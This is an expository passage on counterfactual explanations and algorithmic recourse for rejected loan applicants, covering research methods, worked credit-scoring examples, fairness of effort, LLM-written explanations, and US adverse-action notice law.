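Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, call a decision overdetermined if more than one minimal change would reverse it. Any single counterfactual for such a decision is incomplete because it omits other changes that would have worked for the same person. It also omits the general rule for who gets a loan and the conditions that have to stay as they are. In one of their examples, an applicant would get the loan with an income of €100,000, but not if they also had a conviction for serious financial fraud, so the counterfactual about income is true only on the assumption of a clean record.

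These omissions can hide discrimination. Suppose a bank refuses a woman who earns €50,000 and tells her that it would have approved her at €100,000. This may be true, but the bank might also have approved a man with the same file. The decision is overdetermined, so the bank can choose the explanation about income and never mention sex. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. In their law school example, the explanations for black students included a change of race and those for white students didn't, although the same model scored both groups.

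A lender could avoid the problem by giving every counterfactual that is true of the applicant. Asher and colleagues call this the complete local explanation and doubt that people could take it in, even for an ordinary bank loan. A letter listing 252 combinations of five changes supports their view. They propose a selection instead, which should include counterfactuals that correct whatever the applicant misunderstood or didn't know about the lender's rule, and should reveal any prejudicial factor that affected the decision.

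This suits someone who is surprised by a refusal and wants to know why it happened. It is less suitable for someone planning the next application, who needs to know about feasible changes, surprising or not. It also relies on the bank to disclose its own bias, which is presumably why Asher and colleagues analyse the exchange as a game between parties who may not cooperate.

The 252 combinations can be described simply as "any five of the ten", so anyone who knew the lender's rule would not need the list.

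### Four assumptions behind the advice

Even a well-chosen counterfactual only describes a different record, and the applicant has to work out what to do to achieve it. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) identify four assumptions that this kind of advice depends on. Most of them also apply to ordinary lists of reasons.

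One assumption behind counterfactual explanations is that a change in a feature corresponds to an action. Suppose a lender considers income and length of employment, and tells an applicant to earn more. Taking a better-paid job raises the applicant's income but resets the length of employment, so the applicant may reach the stated income and still not get the loan. Someone who waits for a raise improves on both features and may need a smaller increase than the explanation gives. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out these connections between features, partly because an accurate causal model is hard to build and partly because people can also use counterfactuals to look for errors in their files, where one wrong entry need not affect the others.

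The advice also depends on the assumption that different features can be compared on a single scale. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data equate a year in the same job with $5,000 of annual income, and another whose data equate it with $10,000. Suppose both would approve an applicant who either earned $7,500 more or stayed in the job for another year. On the first lender's scale, the extra income equals a year and a half in the job, so the advice is to stay. On the second lender's scale, it equals nine months, so the advice is to earn more. The applicant's situation is the same in both cases, and neither scale reflects how much money, time or effort the changes would take.

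The best choice also depends on the applicant's other goals. Someone who wants to move to an employer with better health insurance would be unwise to stay just to lengthen their employment record. A higher income is worth having anyway, so it may be the better choice even when the formula treats it as a larger change. An explanation can also do harm by leaving out a feature that should not change. If it recommends a higher income and less debt without mentioning length of employment, the applicant may change careers in the meantime and be rejected again for a reason the lender never disclosed.

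Finally, the advice assumes that the model will stay the same and behave simply. Lenders regularly retrain their models, and may do so while the applicant is still saving. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and her co-authors want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender has to keep even if the model has changed. This would make the advice much more dependable, but the lender would bear the risk of a recession in the meantime, so it would probably want the promise to expire. If the model is not monotonic, an applicant can also overshoot, for instance if it favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. Lenders also set interest rates, so an applicant may follow the advice and receive an expensive loan without learning that a different change would have led to a cheap one.

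### The lender's choice

These gaps leave the lender with a lot of discretion. It decides which features to mention, how to compare them and which interest rate to assume, and Barocas and colleagues warn that it could explain how to qualify for whichever rate earns it the most. Even a well-meaning lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans to recommend the right change, and collecting that information would invade the applicant's privacy. Barocas and colleagues argue that lenders should at least disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest considering a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client.

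In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) explore how lenders might profit from the choice among explanations. They describe a platform on which companies would bid to place an advertisement beside each explanation, since someone who has just learned what to change is an attractive target for advertisers. The lender would receive a share of the revenue, so it would have a reason to favour explanations that attract high bids.

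They simulated this with the German Credit data and DiCE, assuming that four features, including housing and employment, brought in ten times as much revenue per click as the others. When the simulated lender prioritized explanations with these features, projected revenue rose by 110%. Adding a high-revenue feature that the applicant did not need to change raised it by 151%. A padded explanation is no longer minimal, but in most cases the listed changes would still lead to approval, so the applicant would struggle to prove deception.

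The platform is hypothetical, and the size of the increases follows largely from the assumed prices. Favouring the expensive features earns only about 7 cents more per application, averaged over the 75.5 million US credit card applications a year that Greene and colleagues assume. They also simulate a lender that refuses more people to show more advertisements, but they leave out the income from the lost loans, which could easily exceed the extra advertising income. But choosing a different true explanation costs the lender almost nothing, so even a few cents might be enough of an incentive.

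### The applicant's own costs

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the right counterfactual is the one the applicant would find easiest to act on. In her example, a refused applicant could get the loan either by reducing debt by $5,000 and increasing savings by 50%, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. Some people would find it easier to save and others to change jobs. The lender doesn't know which is easier for a given applicant, and it is hard to find out by asking. The answer can also change, for instance if a raise turns out to be harder to get than the applicant expected.

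DiCE's user settings partly meet this objection, since applicants can rule out features or weight them differently. But they would have to put a number on the difficulty of each change before knowing how large a change the lender requires. An interactive tool that let them try out different records would be easier to use. Barocas and colleagues consider such tools and diverse explanations among the most promising solutions, but expect lenders to resist them because enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model.

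Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read. One of her examples scores the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It has five yes-or-no items about age and prior arrests. Four of them add a point and one subtracts a point, and a table converts the total into a risk between 11.9% and 95.3%. An algorithm chose the items and points from data, but people can calculate the score by hand.

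### A published card and pass mark

A credit scorecard can work in the same way. Suppose a lender publishes the following card, on which more points mean more risk, and the highest total it accepts.

| Entry | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior default on file | no | – | yes |
| Debt-to-income ratio | below 30% | 30% to 40% | above 40% |
| Household capital | over three months' expenses | one to three months' | under one month's |

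An applicant with a default, a ratio of 45% and almost no savings gets 2 points for each, or 6 in total. These entries are equal, as the three weights were, but now the applicant can work out every combination of changes that would be enough for approval.

| Highest total accepted | What is enough while the default is on file |
|---|---|
| 4 | a ratio below 30%, or capital over three months' expenses, or both in the middle column |
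| 3 | one of the two in the 0-point column and the other in the middle column |
| 2 | both in the 0-point column |
| 1 | nothing |

If the lender accepts up to 4 points, two half-improvements are as good as one full improvement. An explanation that gives only the nearest record might omit this option, which could be the easiest for someone with a little money to spare each month. The applicant can compare the options without telling the lender anything about rent, family or job prospects, and can switch if a plan fails. In the ten-feature example, a card with one point per problem and a limit of five points would convey all 252 combinations in one line.

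A published card deals with some of the assumptions that Barocas and colleagues identify. Applicants no longer depend on the lender's scale for comparing features, and they can see every feature that counts, including those they should not change. But they still have to work out how to reach the values on the card, and the lender can replace the card before they apply again.

Some other readable models are less helpful unless the lender discloses them in full. Rudin describes a model that refuses a loan if any of several conditions holds, such as a short credit history together with a past bad debt, or four or more past bad debts. She suggests that the lender needs to show a refused applicant only one condition that applies, however many the model contains. One condition is enough to justify the refusal but, as with the public housing rules, an applicant who meets several would still be refused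 after dealing with that one.

### Accuracy and contradictory advice

Rudin argues that a model simple enough to read often predicts about as well as a more complex one when the data consist of meaningful features, as credit records do. This addresses a possible objection from lenders that simple models are less accurate. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which Rudin co-wrote, tested the claim on home equity loans.

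A consumer might receive two messages of the kind that credit agencies send. One praises the consumer for using less than 30% of the available credit and adds that lower is better. The other warns that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. The consumer can't tell whether to open more accounts and use more credit or to borrow less. Opening a new account and never using it would satisfy both messages, but without the scoring rule, nobody can tell whether opening an account would do more good than harm.

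Their own model sorts 23 features into ten groups, such as delinquencies or the length of the credit history. Each feature gets points based on the range its value falls in. The points in each group give a risk estimate, and a weighted combination of the ten estimates gives the overall risk. The model is monotone for every feature with a known direction. An online tool shows every number, such as the 0.782 points removed from a group when an outside risk rating (where higher is better) rises from below 64 to between 64 and 70.

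The model predicted 73.8% of outcomes correctly on records it had not seen. XGBoost, the best of the complex models in the comparison, reached 73.2%, and the neural networks reached at most 73.1%. A version without the groups, which is an ordinary scorecard with more entries, reached 73.6%. The complex models did several points worse when they used the original features instead of the ranges, so much of the accuracy came from choosing good ranges. These results don't support the idea that a readable model has to be less accurate, but they come from one dataset, in which about half of the borrowers ran into serious arrears, and a large lender with more detailed records might gain more from complexity.

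The researchers also list four main factors for each refusal, and these lists have familiar weaknesses. For a demonstration applicant with an estimated risk of 95.2%, two of the four factors were the same feature, with the average age of the accounts listed as both below 48 months and below 69 months. To find out which changes would be enough to reverse the refusal, the applicant would have to use the full model, which Chen and colleagues made public but a commercial lender might not.

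### Gaming

Rudin acknowledges that companies that sell scores have a commercial reason for secrecy, because few customers would pay for a scorecard they could copy. The other common argument for secrecy is that applicants would game a published rule by earning points without becoming safer borrowers. Rudin replies that a rule people can game is badly designed. If the features measure creditworthiness, someone who works to improve their score becomes more creditworthy, which benefits both the applicant and the lender.

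This is convincing for features such as missed payments or the debt-to-income ratio, which are hard to improve without paying bills or reducing debt. It is less convincing for features that only correlate with good repayment. The German Credit data, for example, record whether an applicant has a telephone. If a lender gave points for one, applicants could get a telephone without becoming more able to repay. Even a sensible feature can be easy to manipulate if the lender measures it carelessly. An applicant could borrow from a relative to fill a savings account for a day, but using the average balance over six months would make this much harder.

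A lender that publishes its scorecard must therefore choose its features and measurements more carefully, and may have to give up some that predict well. Partial disclosure is already common. Chen and colleagues list the five categories behind FICO scores with their weights, including 35% for payment history and 30% for amounts owed. These weights give applicants little to game, but they also don't show how paying off $1,000 would change a score. Counterfactual explanations can encourage gaming too, because telling refused applicants that they would have passed with a telephone gives them the same reason to get one as a published scorecard would.

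## From a changed figure to a step the applicant can take

A letter that tells our applicant to lower the debt-to-income ratio to 40% gives a target value, but nobody can change a ratio directly. The applicant could pay off a loan, spread it over more months to lower each payment, or earn more. A single action can change several features. All three actions can produce the same ratio, but they have different effects on the household's savings, its total debt and its ability to repay. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, criticize counterfactual explanations for telling people where they need to get to but not how to get there.

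### The cheapest feasible change

Ustun and colleagues went part of the way from targets to actions by searching only among changes that a person can make, and choosing the cheapest. Their method works for linear models, which approve an applicant if a weighted sum of the features is at least zero. Each changeable feature $j$ gets a list of allowed changes $a_{jk}$, such as closing one, two or three credit cards, and each change has a cost $c_{jk}$. A variable $v_{jk}$ is 1 if the plan includes that change and 0 if it doesn't. The task is then

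$$\min \sum_j\sum_k c_{jk}v_{jk}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j w_j\sum_k a_{jk}v_{jk}\;\ge\;-\sum_j w_jx_j,\qquad \sum_k v_{jk}\le 1 \text{ for each } j$$

where $w_j$ are the model's coefficients and $x_j$ the applicant's current values, including a constant term. The first condition says that the changes must make up the whole shortfall, and the second allows at most one change per feature.

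This is an integer program, and good software exists for solving such problems. In their experiments, it took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest plan or prove that there was none. Searches like DiCE can't provide that proof, since their failure to find a plan doesn't show that none exists. For our applicant, with the default on file, the program would return the easier of the two improvements at the 35% cutoff, both improvements at 25%, and a proof that no plan exists at 15%.

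To offer a choice, the program forbids the combination of features it has just used and searches again. Ustun and colleagues call the list of options a flipset. In one example from credit card data, a refused customer could get credit by raising the latest payment from $0 to $790, or by having a zero balance in four months out of six instead of one. A payment of $515 would be enough if the customer also had one more zero-balance month. The list therefore includes trade-offs between features as well as minimal sets.

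The proofs that no recourse exists can also help lenders. On the same data from 30,000 customers, some versions of the model left people without recourse. The researchers traced the problem to a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted. They suggest replacing it with one for recent defaults, which would eventually give people like our applicant a way to qualify again.

But each entry in a flipset is still a set of target values and, like other counterfactuals, leaves out the features that have to stay as they are.

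### Actions with side effects

The integer program adds the chosen changes to the applicant's record and assumes that nothing else changes. Karimi and colleagues show how this assumption can fail, using the example of an applicant who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves if salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000, and this applicant's total is $200,000. If only one figure changes, the applicant needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

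However, people in this example save 30% of their salary. A salary of $85,000 therefore also brings an extra $3,000 in savings, and $85,000 plus five times $28,000 is exactly $225,000. A raise of $10,000 is enough, although the counterfactual asked for $25,000. (The savings would take a while to build up, which the example ignores.)

To calculate such effects, one needs a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on others. The equation here is that the balance equals 30% of salary plus a personal remainder, which for this applicant is $2,500. The calculation has three steps: work out the remainders from the current record, put in the action, and recompute the other features with the remainders unchanged. A feature that the person doesn't act on directly becomes

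$$x_i'=x_i+f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i')-f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ are the features that influence it, $\mathrm{pa}_i'$ are their new values and $f_i$ is the equation. If the person does act on it, the calculation depends on how. Someone who borrows from family to top up a bank balance usually goes on saving from salary as well, so the two effects add up.

The search then minimizes the effort the actions require, not the size of the change in the record. If the causal model is correct and both plans are feasible, the plan this search finds never takes more effort than one read off a counterfactual. Among 50 people with unfavourable predictions in the German Credit data, plans read off counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. The counterfactual plan required one 32-year-old man to wait six years for approval, while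 the causal plan had him wait one year and ask for $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period by two months.

Those figures depend on a chosen formula for effort and on causal equations that the researchers fitted to four features by linear regression. Karimi and colleagues concede that the true causal model is rarely known, which they call their method's main limitation. They reply that methods without a causal model still rely on the causal assumption that features don't affect each other or that people can hold them fixed without effort. That assumption is clearly false for income, debt and savings, so using a rough causal model may still give better advice than leaving one out.

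### Spending savings on debt

Our applicant's ratio and capital had equal weights, and a letter would list them as separate reasons. To see how they interact, suppose the household earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,720 of it towards debts, a ratio of 43%. It has $4,000 in savings and no other assets. The lender counts a ratio above 40% as high and capital below $6,000 as low. One of the debts is a car loan with $3,000 left to pay at $200 a month. We ignore interest.

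Paying off the car loan from savings lowers the ratio to 38% but leaves only $1,000. The table shows the result for a household with no extra money and for one that has just received a windfall, with the default still on file in both cases.

| Windfall | Car loan | Ratio | Savings | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | keep | 43% | $4,000 | 40% |
| none | pay off | 38% | $1,000 | 30% |
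| $2,000 | keep | 43% | $6,000 | 30% |
| $2,000 | pay off | 38% | $3,000 | 30% |
| $5,000 | keep | 43% | $9,000 | 30% |
| $5,000 | pay off | 38% | $6,000 | 20% |

Without a windfall, paying off the loan brings immediate approval at the 35% cutoff, because capital was already low and the model treats $4,000 and $1,000 the same. With $2,000 extra, paying off the loan fixes the debt problem but makes capital low again. With $5,000 extra, the household can fix both, and a lender with a 25% cutoff approves.

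If there is no windfall and the cutoff is 25%, paying off the car loan early gains almost nothing. Suppose the household can save $100 a month on top of its loan payments. If it pays off the loan now, it can save $300 a month and needs 17 months to get from $1,000 to $6,000. If it keeps its savings, the loan ends after 15 months, when savings have reached $5,500, and two more months at $300 bring them past $6,000. Both plans take the same time because using savings to pay off debt leaves the household no richer. Early repayment would save some interest but leave the household with little to fall back on in the meantime.

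A raise of $300 a month works much better. It lowers the ratio to 40% at once, and if the household saves the whole raise, savings reach $6,000 in five months. The letter would describe all these plans the same way, as improving the ratio and the capital.

The step can raise the estimated risk if the model uses the exact amounts. Suppose each percentage point of the ratio adds 1 point of risk and each missing $1,000 of savings adds 2. If the reference applicant has a ratio of 33% and savings of $9,000, the two weights are again 10 points each. Paying off the car loan lowers the ratio, which removes 5 points, but it also reduces savings, which adds 6, so the estimate rises from 40% to 41%. If the loan had only $1,000 left at the same monthly payment, the estimate would fall to 37%. The ratio depends on the monthly payment, but savings fall by the whole remaining balance, so this step works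 best on a loan that is nearly paid off.

Lowering the ratio reduces the applicant's savings if the money comes from savings, but not if it comes from overtime. A causal model of the features alone couldn't capture this difference, so the model has to include the action itself and its effect on each feature. Karimi and colleagues mention actions that change several features at once, such as taking a better-paid job, but leave them to later work.

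### Breaking a tie by cost

When either of two equally weighted changes would be enough, we can choose between them by what each requires of the applicant, but the choice depends on whether we measure that in dollars or time. At the 35% cutoff, our applicant could pay off the $3,000 car loan or save another $2,000. Saving takes $1,000 less but 17 months, while the applicant can repay the loan today.

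Ustun and colleagues measure the cost of a change by how many percentiles it moves someone in the population's ranking on that feature. This avoids comparing dollars with months. One of their formulas takes the largest shift among the features in the plan, so a cost of 0.25 means that the applicant must move at least 25 percentiles on some feature. The other assigns a higher cost to changes near the top. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income halves the share of people above the applicant and has a cost of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), while moving from the 50th to the 55th has a cost of 0.11.

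Percentiles, like the distances used to find counterfactuals, depend on how much other people differ, and are a poor measure of how hard a change is for this applicant. By default, Ustun and colleagues treat a one-percentile change as equally difficult for every feature, but they let an expert adjust this.

Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, list three possible sources for the cost weights: the lender's expertise, data on how applicants typically improve, and the applicant. Their example shows why the applicant's input matters. For a mortgage applicant with an income of $92,000 and a credit score of 662, they calculate five plans that require almost identical effort.

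| | Plan 2 | Plan 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | +14.44 | +6.42 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | −0.44 points | −3.11 points |
| Loan amount | −$1,920 | −$850 |
| Number of borrowers | +1 | +1 |
| Annual income | +$6,980 | +$99,320 |
| Calculated effort | 0.1587 | 0.1602 |

Plan 5 would more than double the applicant's income, but its calculated effort is only 1% higher than Plan 2's. Few applicants would find the two almost equally hard. All five plans also require a second borrower, whom someone living alone may be unable to find, and treat the credit score as something the applicant can change directly. Karimi and colleagues put the score in a separate category of features that can change but that nobody can act on, since it moves only as a result of other actions. Telling the applicant to gain 14 points therefore gives them another target value without saying how to reach it.

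The plans should be compared by how hard each would be for the applicant, who has to carry one out. The lender doesn't need to know this if it offers both plans and states how much money and time each would take. If it shows only the plan that comes out easiest under its cost formula, it makes the choice for the applicant.

### Why effort differs between groups

One group may need more effort than another because its refused members are further from the cutoff, or because the same change is harder for them. An extra $300 a month is a 15% raise for someone who earns $2,000 and a 5% raise for someone who earns $6,000.

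The lender's choice of training data can create the first kind of difference. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on borrowers of all ages and another without anyone under 35, then set both to approve the same share of people. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. A typical 28-year-old had four ways to get approved under the first model and one under the second. The differences were smaller for other age groups.

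Fang and colleagues studied 9,195 American mortgages from 2018. Male and female borrowers had nearly the same repayment rates and credit scores, but the men had higher incomes and larger loans. The researchers used a logistic regression to classify borrowers as approved or refused. Even after they adjusted the model to approve men and women at similar rates, refused women were further from approval on average than refused men. They call this masked inequality because an audit of approval rates would miss it.

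Adding a penalty for unequal effort to the model's training reduced the gap by more than half with little loss of accuracy. A version that accounted for causal effects reduced it by over 90%, but was less accurate and increased the lender's expected losses.

The size of the original gap is uncertain, because a standard measure of the distance between the men's and women's effort distributions averaged 0.125 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.093. All the borrowers had also actually received their mortgages, so the "refused" ones are those the model would have turned down.

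There is also a question of what the measure captures. For a logistic regression without binding limits on the changes, the effort formula is

$$\text{effort}=\frac{\text{log-odds needed for approval}-\text{applicant's log-odds}}{\lVert W^{-1/2}w\rVert}$$

where $w$ contains the model's coefficients, $W$ contains the cost weights, and the log-odds are those of repayment. If everyone has the same cost weights, the denominator is the same for everyone. Effort is then just the gap in scores, rescaled, and the finding means that refused women had lower scores than refused men. The formula can't show whether a given raise or repayment is harder for women, which would require different weights for different people. Fang and colleagues themselves say that a gap in effort isn't enough to establish unfair treatment, since one group may be further from the cutoff for reasons that do bear on repayment.

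### Naming the step

A lender's letter could also name an action for the applicant to take. Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, tested whether people would like this. They recruited 70 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the answers of the 54 who gave meaningful reasons for their choices. Each participant played a loan officer in 15 scenarios built from Lending Club records, nine of them refusals, and ranked three explanations for the customer.

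All three explanations gave the target value, for example an income above $42,000. The first added only background information, to match the others in length. The second named a specific action, such as paying off a car loan. The third named a general kind of action, such as reducing total debt.

| Explanation | First choice, all scenarios | First choice, refusals only |
|---|---|---|
| Target and specific action | 49% | 55% |
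| Target and general kind of action | 26% | 25% |
| Target only | 25% | 20% |

People who preferred a specific action often said that it made the customer's next step clear, while those who preferred a general one liked that it left the customer more options. But the preference for specific actions almost disappeared in a scenario about Evan, who earned $30,000 and needed $42,000. The suggestions were to change jobs, take a second job or get a promotion, and several participants found them condescending. One pointed out that Evan might not be able to increase his income. Some also wanted to know more about the customers' finances before judging whether a step was feasible.

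The participants were right to ask, because "Pay off your car loan", the sort of step most of them preferred, can bring approval, change nothing or raise the estimated risk in our example. The study measured what people playing loan officers would choose to send, so it can't show whether applicants would act on the advice or whether it would work. Singh and colleagues say this needs further research. A direct test would be to give people the same household budget and different explanations, ask them to choose a step, and run the resulting record through the lender's model. The most popular explanation could lead to the fewest approvals.

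They also propose a way to plan steps whose results are uncertain. It represents the applicant's possible situations as states, and gives each action a cost and a probability of leading to each new state. A second job that the applicant has a one in three chance of finding would then count for less than a repayment they are sure to make. The methods of Ustun and Karimi don't allow for this difference.

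In later work, Singh, Miller and colleagues (*An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, 2024) developed seven questions for rating how actionable an explanation is, because researchers had mostly relied on their own intuition. Researchers can use these ratings to find explanations that leave people with no idea what to do. The advice still has to be checked against the lender's model, because it may seem actionable yet leave the applicant above the cutoff.

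### Advice written by a language model

Language models can turn a table of weights into a friendly letter, and they can also be asked to add advice. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on Lending Club loans. When the prompt included the ranking of features, they almost always kept the right ones at the top. When they had to work out the ranking themselves, it generally agreed poorly with the credit model's. Worked examples in the prompt helped with a logistic regression, but not consistently with XGBoost.

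Stronger language models have appeared since and might guess the rankings better, but they wouldn't solve our applicant's problem. A prompt that contains only the applicant's features and the three weights of 10 points is the same whether the lender's cutoff is 35%, 25% or 15%. No language model can work out from it that the applicant needs one change for the first lender and two for the second, so a model can only recommend improving everything or guess.

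Good writing can make such gaps harder to notice. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses SHAP values to explain medical predictions. One language model plans the explanation, a second writes it and a third checks it. In one case, the draft for a patient listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive stroke prediction, although both had lowered the estimate. The checker caught the error and sent the draft back. It also rejects claims that a feature causes the illness, and any advice on treatment or lifestyle.

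A ban on advice makes sense when weights are the only evidence, but a lender can also run its own model. It could calculate the feasible plans first and have the language model describe them without changing the figures. The language model could also ask the applicant about savings, rent and job prospects, and pass the answers to the program that searches for plans. The promise of approval would then come from the lender's model, and the language model would only have to report it correctly.

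### If the model changes before the applicant returns

Most of these plans take months, and by then the lender may have a new model or a stricter cutoff. One could object that precise advice is worse than vague advice, because the applicant relies on it. Fang and colleagues say their plans don't guarantee approval, because applicants' circumstances, models and lending policies may change.

Plans that require the least effort are especially vulnerable to a change in the lender's requirement. Fang and colleagues prove that, for features that vary continuously and under mild conditions, such a plan ends exactly at the cutoff, because going further would take more effort. In the example from Karimi and colleagues, the recommended $10,000 raise brings the applicant exactly to the cutoff. If the lender increased its requirement by 2%, to $229,500, the applicant would need a raise of $11,800 and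 would be refused with only $10,000.

The obvious remedy is to recommend plans with a buffer. Ustun and colleagues suggest this to protect people who accidentally change a feature that the list doesn't mention, but a buffer would also protect against a small change in the model. Some actions already provide one. Paying off the car loan takes our applicant's ratio to 38%, two points below the lender's limit, while a raise of $300 a month takes it only to 40%. If the lender lowered its limit to 39%, paying off the loan would still be enough, but the raise would not.

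A buffer means the applicant has to do more, and no reasonable buffer would cover a large change, such as a cutoff that drops from 35% to 25%. The lender could protect the applicant from such changes by promising to honour the plan until a stated date. A lender that won't promise this should at least give the date of the calculation and the margin, so that the applicant can decide whether a slow plan is worth starting. A plan that also leaves the household better off, such as paying off expensive debt, is less risky than one whose only benefit is approval.

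### A better score without a better borrower

An action can also bring approval without making the applicant much more likely to repay. Our applicant could spread the remaining $3,000 of the car loan over 38 months instead of 15. The monthly payment would fall from $200 to $79 and the ratio to just under 40%, so the lender with the 35% cutoff would approve. The household would owe as much as before and would pay more in total because of interest. The extra room in its monthly budget may make it slightly more likely to repay, but probably not by as much as the 10-point drop in its estimated risk suggests.

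Flipsets can contain stranger advice. In the list that Ustun and colleagues generated for the 28-year-old under the model trained on all ages, the changes include having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none, and using slightly more of the available credit. Their lists for German Credit include getting a telephone. All of these changes improve the score in a linear model that has learned correlations from past borrowers, and the search has no information that would rule out a late payment as a bad idea.

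A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, but the borrower may lose more. Ustun and colleagues point out that helping someone who is likely to default get a loan can harm them, unless the change that gets them approved also makes them better able to repay. This is a good reason to leave some actions out of the advice, but a weaker reason to give none, because applicants will then try things anyway and be less likely to pick one that helps them repay. Credit bureaus already offer simulators that show people how different actions would change their scores.

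Ustun and colleagues propose listing every plan that would reverse the decision and keeping only those likely to improve repayment as well. They also suggest measuring how strongly a model rewards manipulation. A lender would compare the easiest plan that changes only features with a causal effect on repayment, such as income, with the easiest plan that may also change others, such as social media activity. If the second is much easier, the model gives applicants a reason to work on features that don't affect repayment.

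Both proposals require the lender to know which changes improve repayment, and its records don't show this directly. Borrowers with low debt ratios may default less because they are careful with money, in which case an applicant who lowers their ratio by stretching out a loan won't become as likely to repay as those borrowers are. To find out, a lender would have to follow people who made a particular change after a refusal and later received a loan, and compare their repayment with that of similar borrowers who hadn't made the change.

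## What the law requires lenders to tell a rejected applicant

Our applicant's lender could run its model on changed records and offer a plan that fits the household's budget, but in most places the law doesn't require this. In the United States, a letter that lists the prior default, the debt-to-income ratio and household capital normally satisfies federal law, even if it doesn't indicate what would lead to approval. EU law gives applicants a right to more explanation, and the EU's highest court has suggested that the explanation could describe how different data would have changed the result.

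### What the reasons are for

Cheon and colleagues give three aims for US refusal letters: exposing discrimination, revealing errors and supporting recourse. A list of equally weighted reasons can serve the first two fairly well. Suppose the letter lists three reasons, and one is a default that belongs to someone else with a similar name. The equal weighting hardly matters here, because the applicant can quickly check all three entries, and each is right or wrong regardless of the others. The list is less useful for recourse, because each improvement can take months and one may not be enough.

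The list can help expose discrimination because it commits the lender to specific reasons. If the lender gives a woman these three reasons but approves men with the same three problems, the reasons don't fully explain her rejection. Applicants rarely see other people's files, but a regulator or a court can demand them. The list is less useful when a permitted feature, such as household capital, puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage.

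When the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, it wanted to help rejected applicants improve their credit status. In its report, the Senate committee said it expected them to learn where and how that status fell short. But Congress only required lenders to state their reasons for refusal, and addressing those reasons doesn't always lead to approval.

### Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons for the decision. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explains in an official commentary. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A rejection letter, known as an adverse action notice, can either give the reasons or tell the applicant about the right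 to receive them, so some applicants have to ask for them.

The lender must give its principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors it considered or scored. It can't leave out a principal reason, even one with no obvious link to creditworthiness, such as the age of a car. This gives a list of principal reasons an advantage over a single counterfactual, which can be true and still omit an embarrassing factor.

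The CFPB sets no maximum number of reasons, though it remarks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. In the earlier example, five features contribute equally. If four of them are principal reasons, it is hard to see why the fifth isn't, so a lender that drops one to get down to four takes a legal risk and misleads the applicant.

The lender also "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". In the CFPB's example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. Our applicant's letter could therefore list only "prior default, debt-to-income ratio, household capital" and omit the weights, the lender's risk estimate and the cutoff.

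Bankers Compliance's *Regulation B*, a consultancy's guide, tells lenders that the reasons in a rejection letter should make clear what applicants would need to fix to have a chance of qualifying later. This is sensible advice, but the CFPB's commentary doesn't require it.

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, may also require a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The CFPB says that disclosing these factors doesn't replace giving the lender's own reasons for the rejection. An applicant may receive two lists, one about the credit score and one about the lender's decision, and still not know what changes would have been enough for approval.

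### Choosing reasons by comparison with averages

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons for a rejection based on a scoring system. In one, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. In the other, it uses the average for all applicants. Either way, the reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. Lenders can use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

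Both methods are feature attributions with a prescribed baseline. For a scorecard without interactions, the second gives the same values as SHAP with all applicants as the baseline. The first depends on the cutoff, which determines who only just passed. In our three-feature model, applicants who just passed have two problems at a 35% cutoff, one at 25%, and none at 15%. The table shows the comparison in percentage points of risk, assuming the three problems are equally common within each group.

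| Cutoff | Risk of those who just passed | Average contribution of each problem in that group | Our applicant's excess on each factor | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 30% | 6.7 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 25% | 20% | 3.3 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 15% | 10% | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Each problem counts for 10 points, so the total excess determines how many changes the applicant needs to make, and this number differs between the three lenders. But the law only requires a lender to name the factors, and the three factors tie at every cutoff, so all three lenders send identical letters.

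Comparing the applicant with everyone who applied can break the tie unhelpfully. If 10% of all applicants have a default, 40% have a high ratio and 50% have little capital, the average contributions are 1, 4 and 5 points, and our applicant exceeds them by 9, 6 and 5. The default ranks first because it is rare, although it is the only problem the applicant can't work on.

### Notices that say what is needed

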